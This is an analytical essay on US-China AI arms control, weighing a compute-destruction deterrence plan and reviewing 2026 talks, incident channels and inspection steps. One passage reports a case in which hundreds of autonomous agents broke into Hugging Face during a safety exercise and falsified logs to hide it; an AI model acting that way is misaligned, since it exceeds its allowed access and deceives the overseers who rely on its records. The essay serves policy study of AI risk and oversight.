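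The plan has two answers to this. It relies on the threat to destroy compute to keep anyone from using it for a breakout, and it treats hardware as safer to build up than algorithms. One reply in *additional research for plan a* points out that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, so progress from hardware keeps the legal projects ahead. Forethought agrees that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning they cannot follow.

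Its main doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States broke the deal in 2040. It would by then hold 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one. But each could also keep in storage, safe from attack, about as much compute as it had before the deal. If China destroyed the American data centres and lost its own in return, only the stored chips would remain, and the American advantage would be ten to one. The United States could also have copied its new model elsewhere before the attack.

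China might therefore do better by joining the race than by punishing the United States. Fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between nuclear powers, but here it would discourage China from the attack that the deal depends on. China would attack only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion might kill everyone, and the leaders who were convinced of this may have left office by then. Larger Chinese reserves would help, but they would require Washington to give up the advantage that makes the deal tolerable to it.

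Enforcing the deal would also mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries. Destroying data centres is of little use if the cheater can quickly rebuild them, so the plan puts chip factories and robots where the other side can destroy them too. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax some export controls on chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against an attack like this.

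More participants make the threat less certain. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within China's reach but not America's. The United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cooperate on a breakout.

Forethought's possible solution is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres after a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy two economies. It would also conflict with the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen that people must take part in military decisions involving AI.

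Forethought suggests starting the other way round, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. Countries could add hardware later if they became confident that they could catch cheaters, whereas few would agree to destroy hardware they had already built. The drawback is that better software leaks to covert projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards letting software improve first. Its argument for keeping options open is persuasive, because before building up compute, governments could learn whether inspectors can detect a violation within hours.

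Forethought also worries that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both chips and algorithms, so China would be more likely to win if the deal collapsed. But it thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance. Officials in Washington may well worry more about Chinese dominance.

### What the two governments have agreed

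Neither government has proposed anything like Plan A. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks began as part of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue within those negotiations during the eighth round, in September.

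Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

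The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange to happen "by" November. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the talks described in the two texts probably cover the same things. Still, the governments couldn't produce a single text for even two sentences of agreement, and a treaty on training limits would need hundreds of definitions.

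Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and probably appoint technical staff.

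Domestic reporting comes first because Washington can only warn Beijing about an attack by AI agents if the company involved notices it and tells the government. In VOA's example, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into systems in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

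The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They signed the first SALT agreement the following year. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

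Treasury Secretary Bessent described the next stage in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, and said they should have no illusions about their differences.

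Sharing test methods would be a small but useful step, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities unless both countries measure those abilities in the same way. But a country that shares its test for whether a model can help design a weapon may also reveal something about how to design one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks. It mentions an action plan for the overall relationship but does not mention the AI dialogue or any new limits.

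The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

In his television interview that same day, Bessent said American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing therefore heard about shared guardrails and a permanent American lead on the same day, and it has seen far more evidence that the US is pursuing the lead.

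### What is missing before any checkpoint

The agreements so far are at the beginning of the path:

| Step | What the two sides would have to settle | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Who meets, and how often | Begun, within the trade talks |
| Incident channel | Which incidents count, who reports them, who answers | Agreed, with no published terms |
| Declaring chips and data centres | What to count, and how to treat sites abroad | Nothing announced |
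| Inspection | Who builds the devices, and which sites stay closed | Nothing announced |
| Limits on training | The thresholds, and what to do about existing models | "Joint guardrails" promised, with no details |
| Means to stop a violator | Who may disable what, and on what evidence | Nothing announced |
| Authority over both countries | Appointments, votes and vetoes | Washington rejects it |

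The talks and the channel pass the test because neither side gives up anything by taking part. For the same reason, they do little to build trust, though they may prevent an accidental war. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it less willing to accept limits now.

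The AI talks could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI, because they are part of the trade talks and depend on the trade truce, which runs out in January. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their earlier meetings produced the truce and the AI channel together, and Beijing could suspend one to get its way on the other.

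The easiest next step would be for both governments to declare their largest data centres. Neither side would lose much security, and each could learn something about the other's intentions from a false declaration. Without waiting for the other, each government could also require its own companies to report incidents.

Work on inspections would need to start much earlier than the diplomatic timetable suggests. If the monitoring devices take one to a few years to develop, that work would have to begin by 2027 for a deal in 2029. The two governments could develop and test the devices together without agreeing to any limit on AI, and each could try to defeat them before relying on them.
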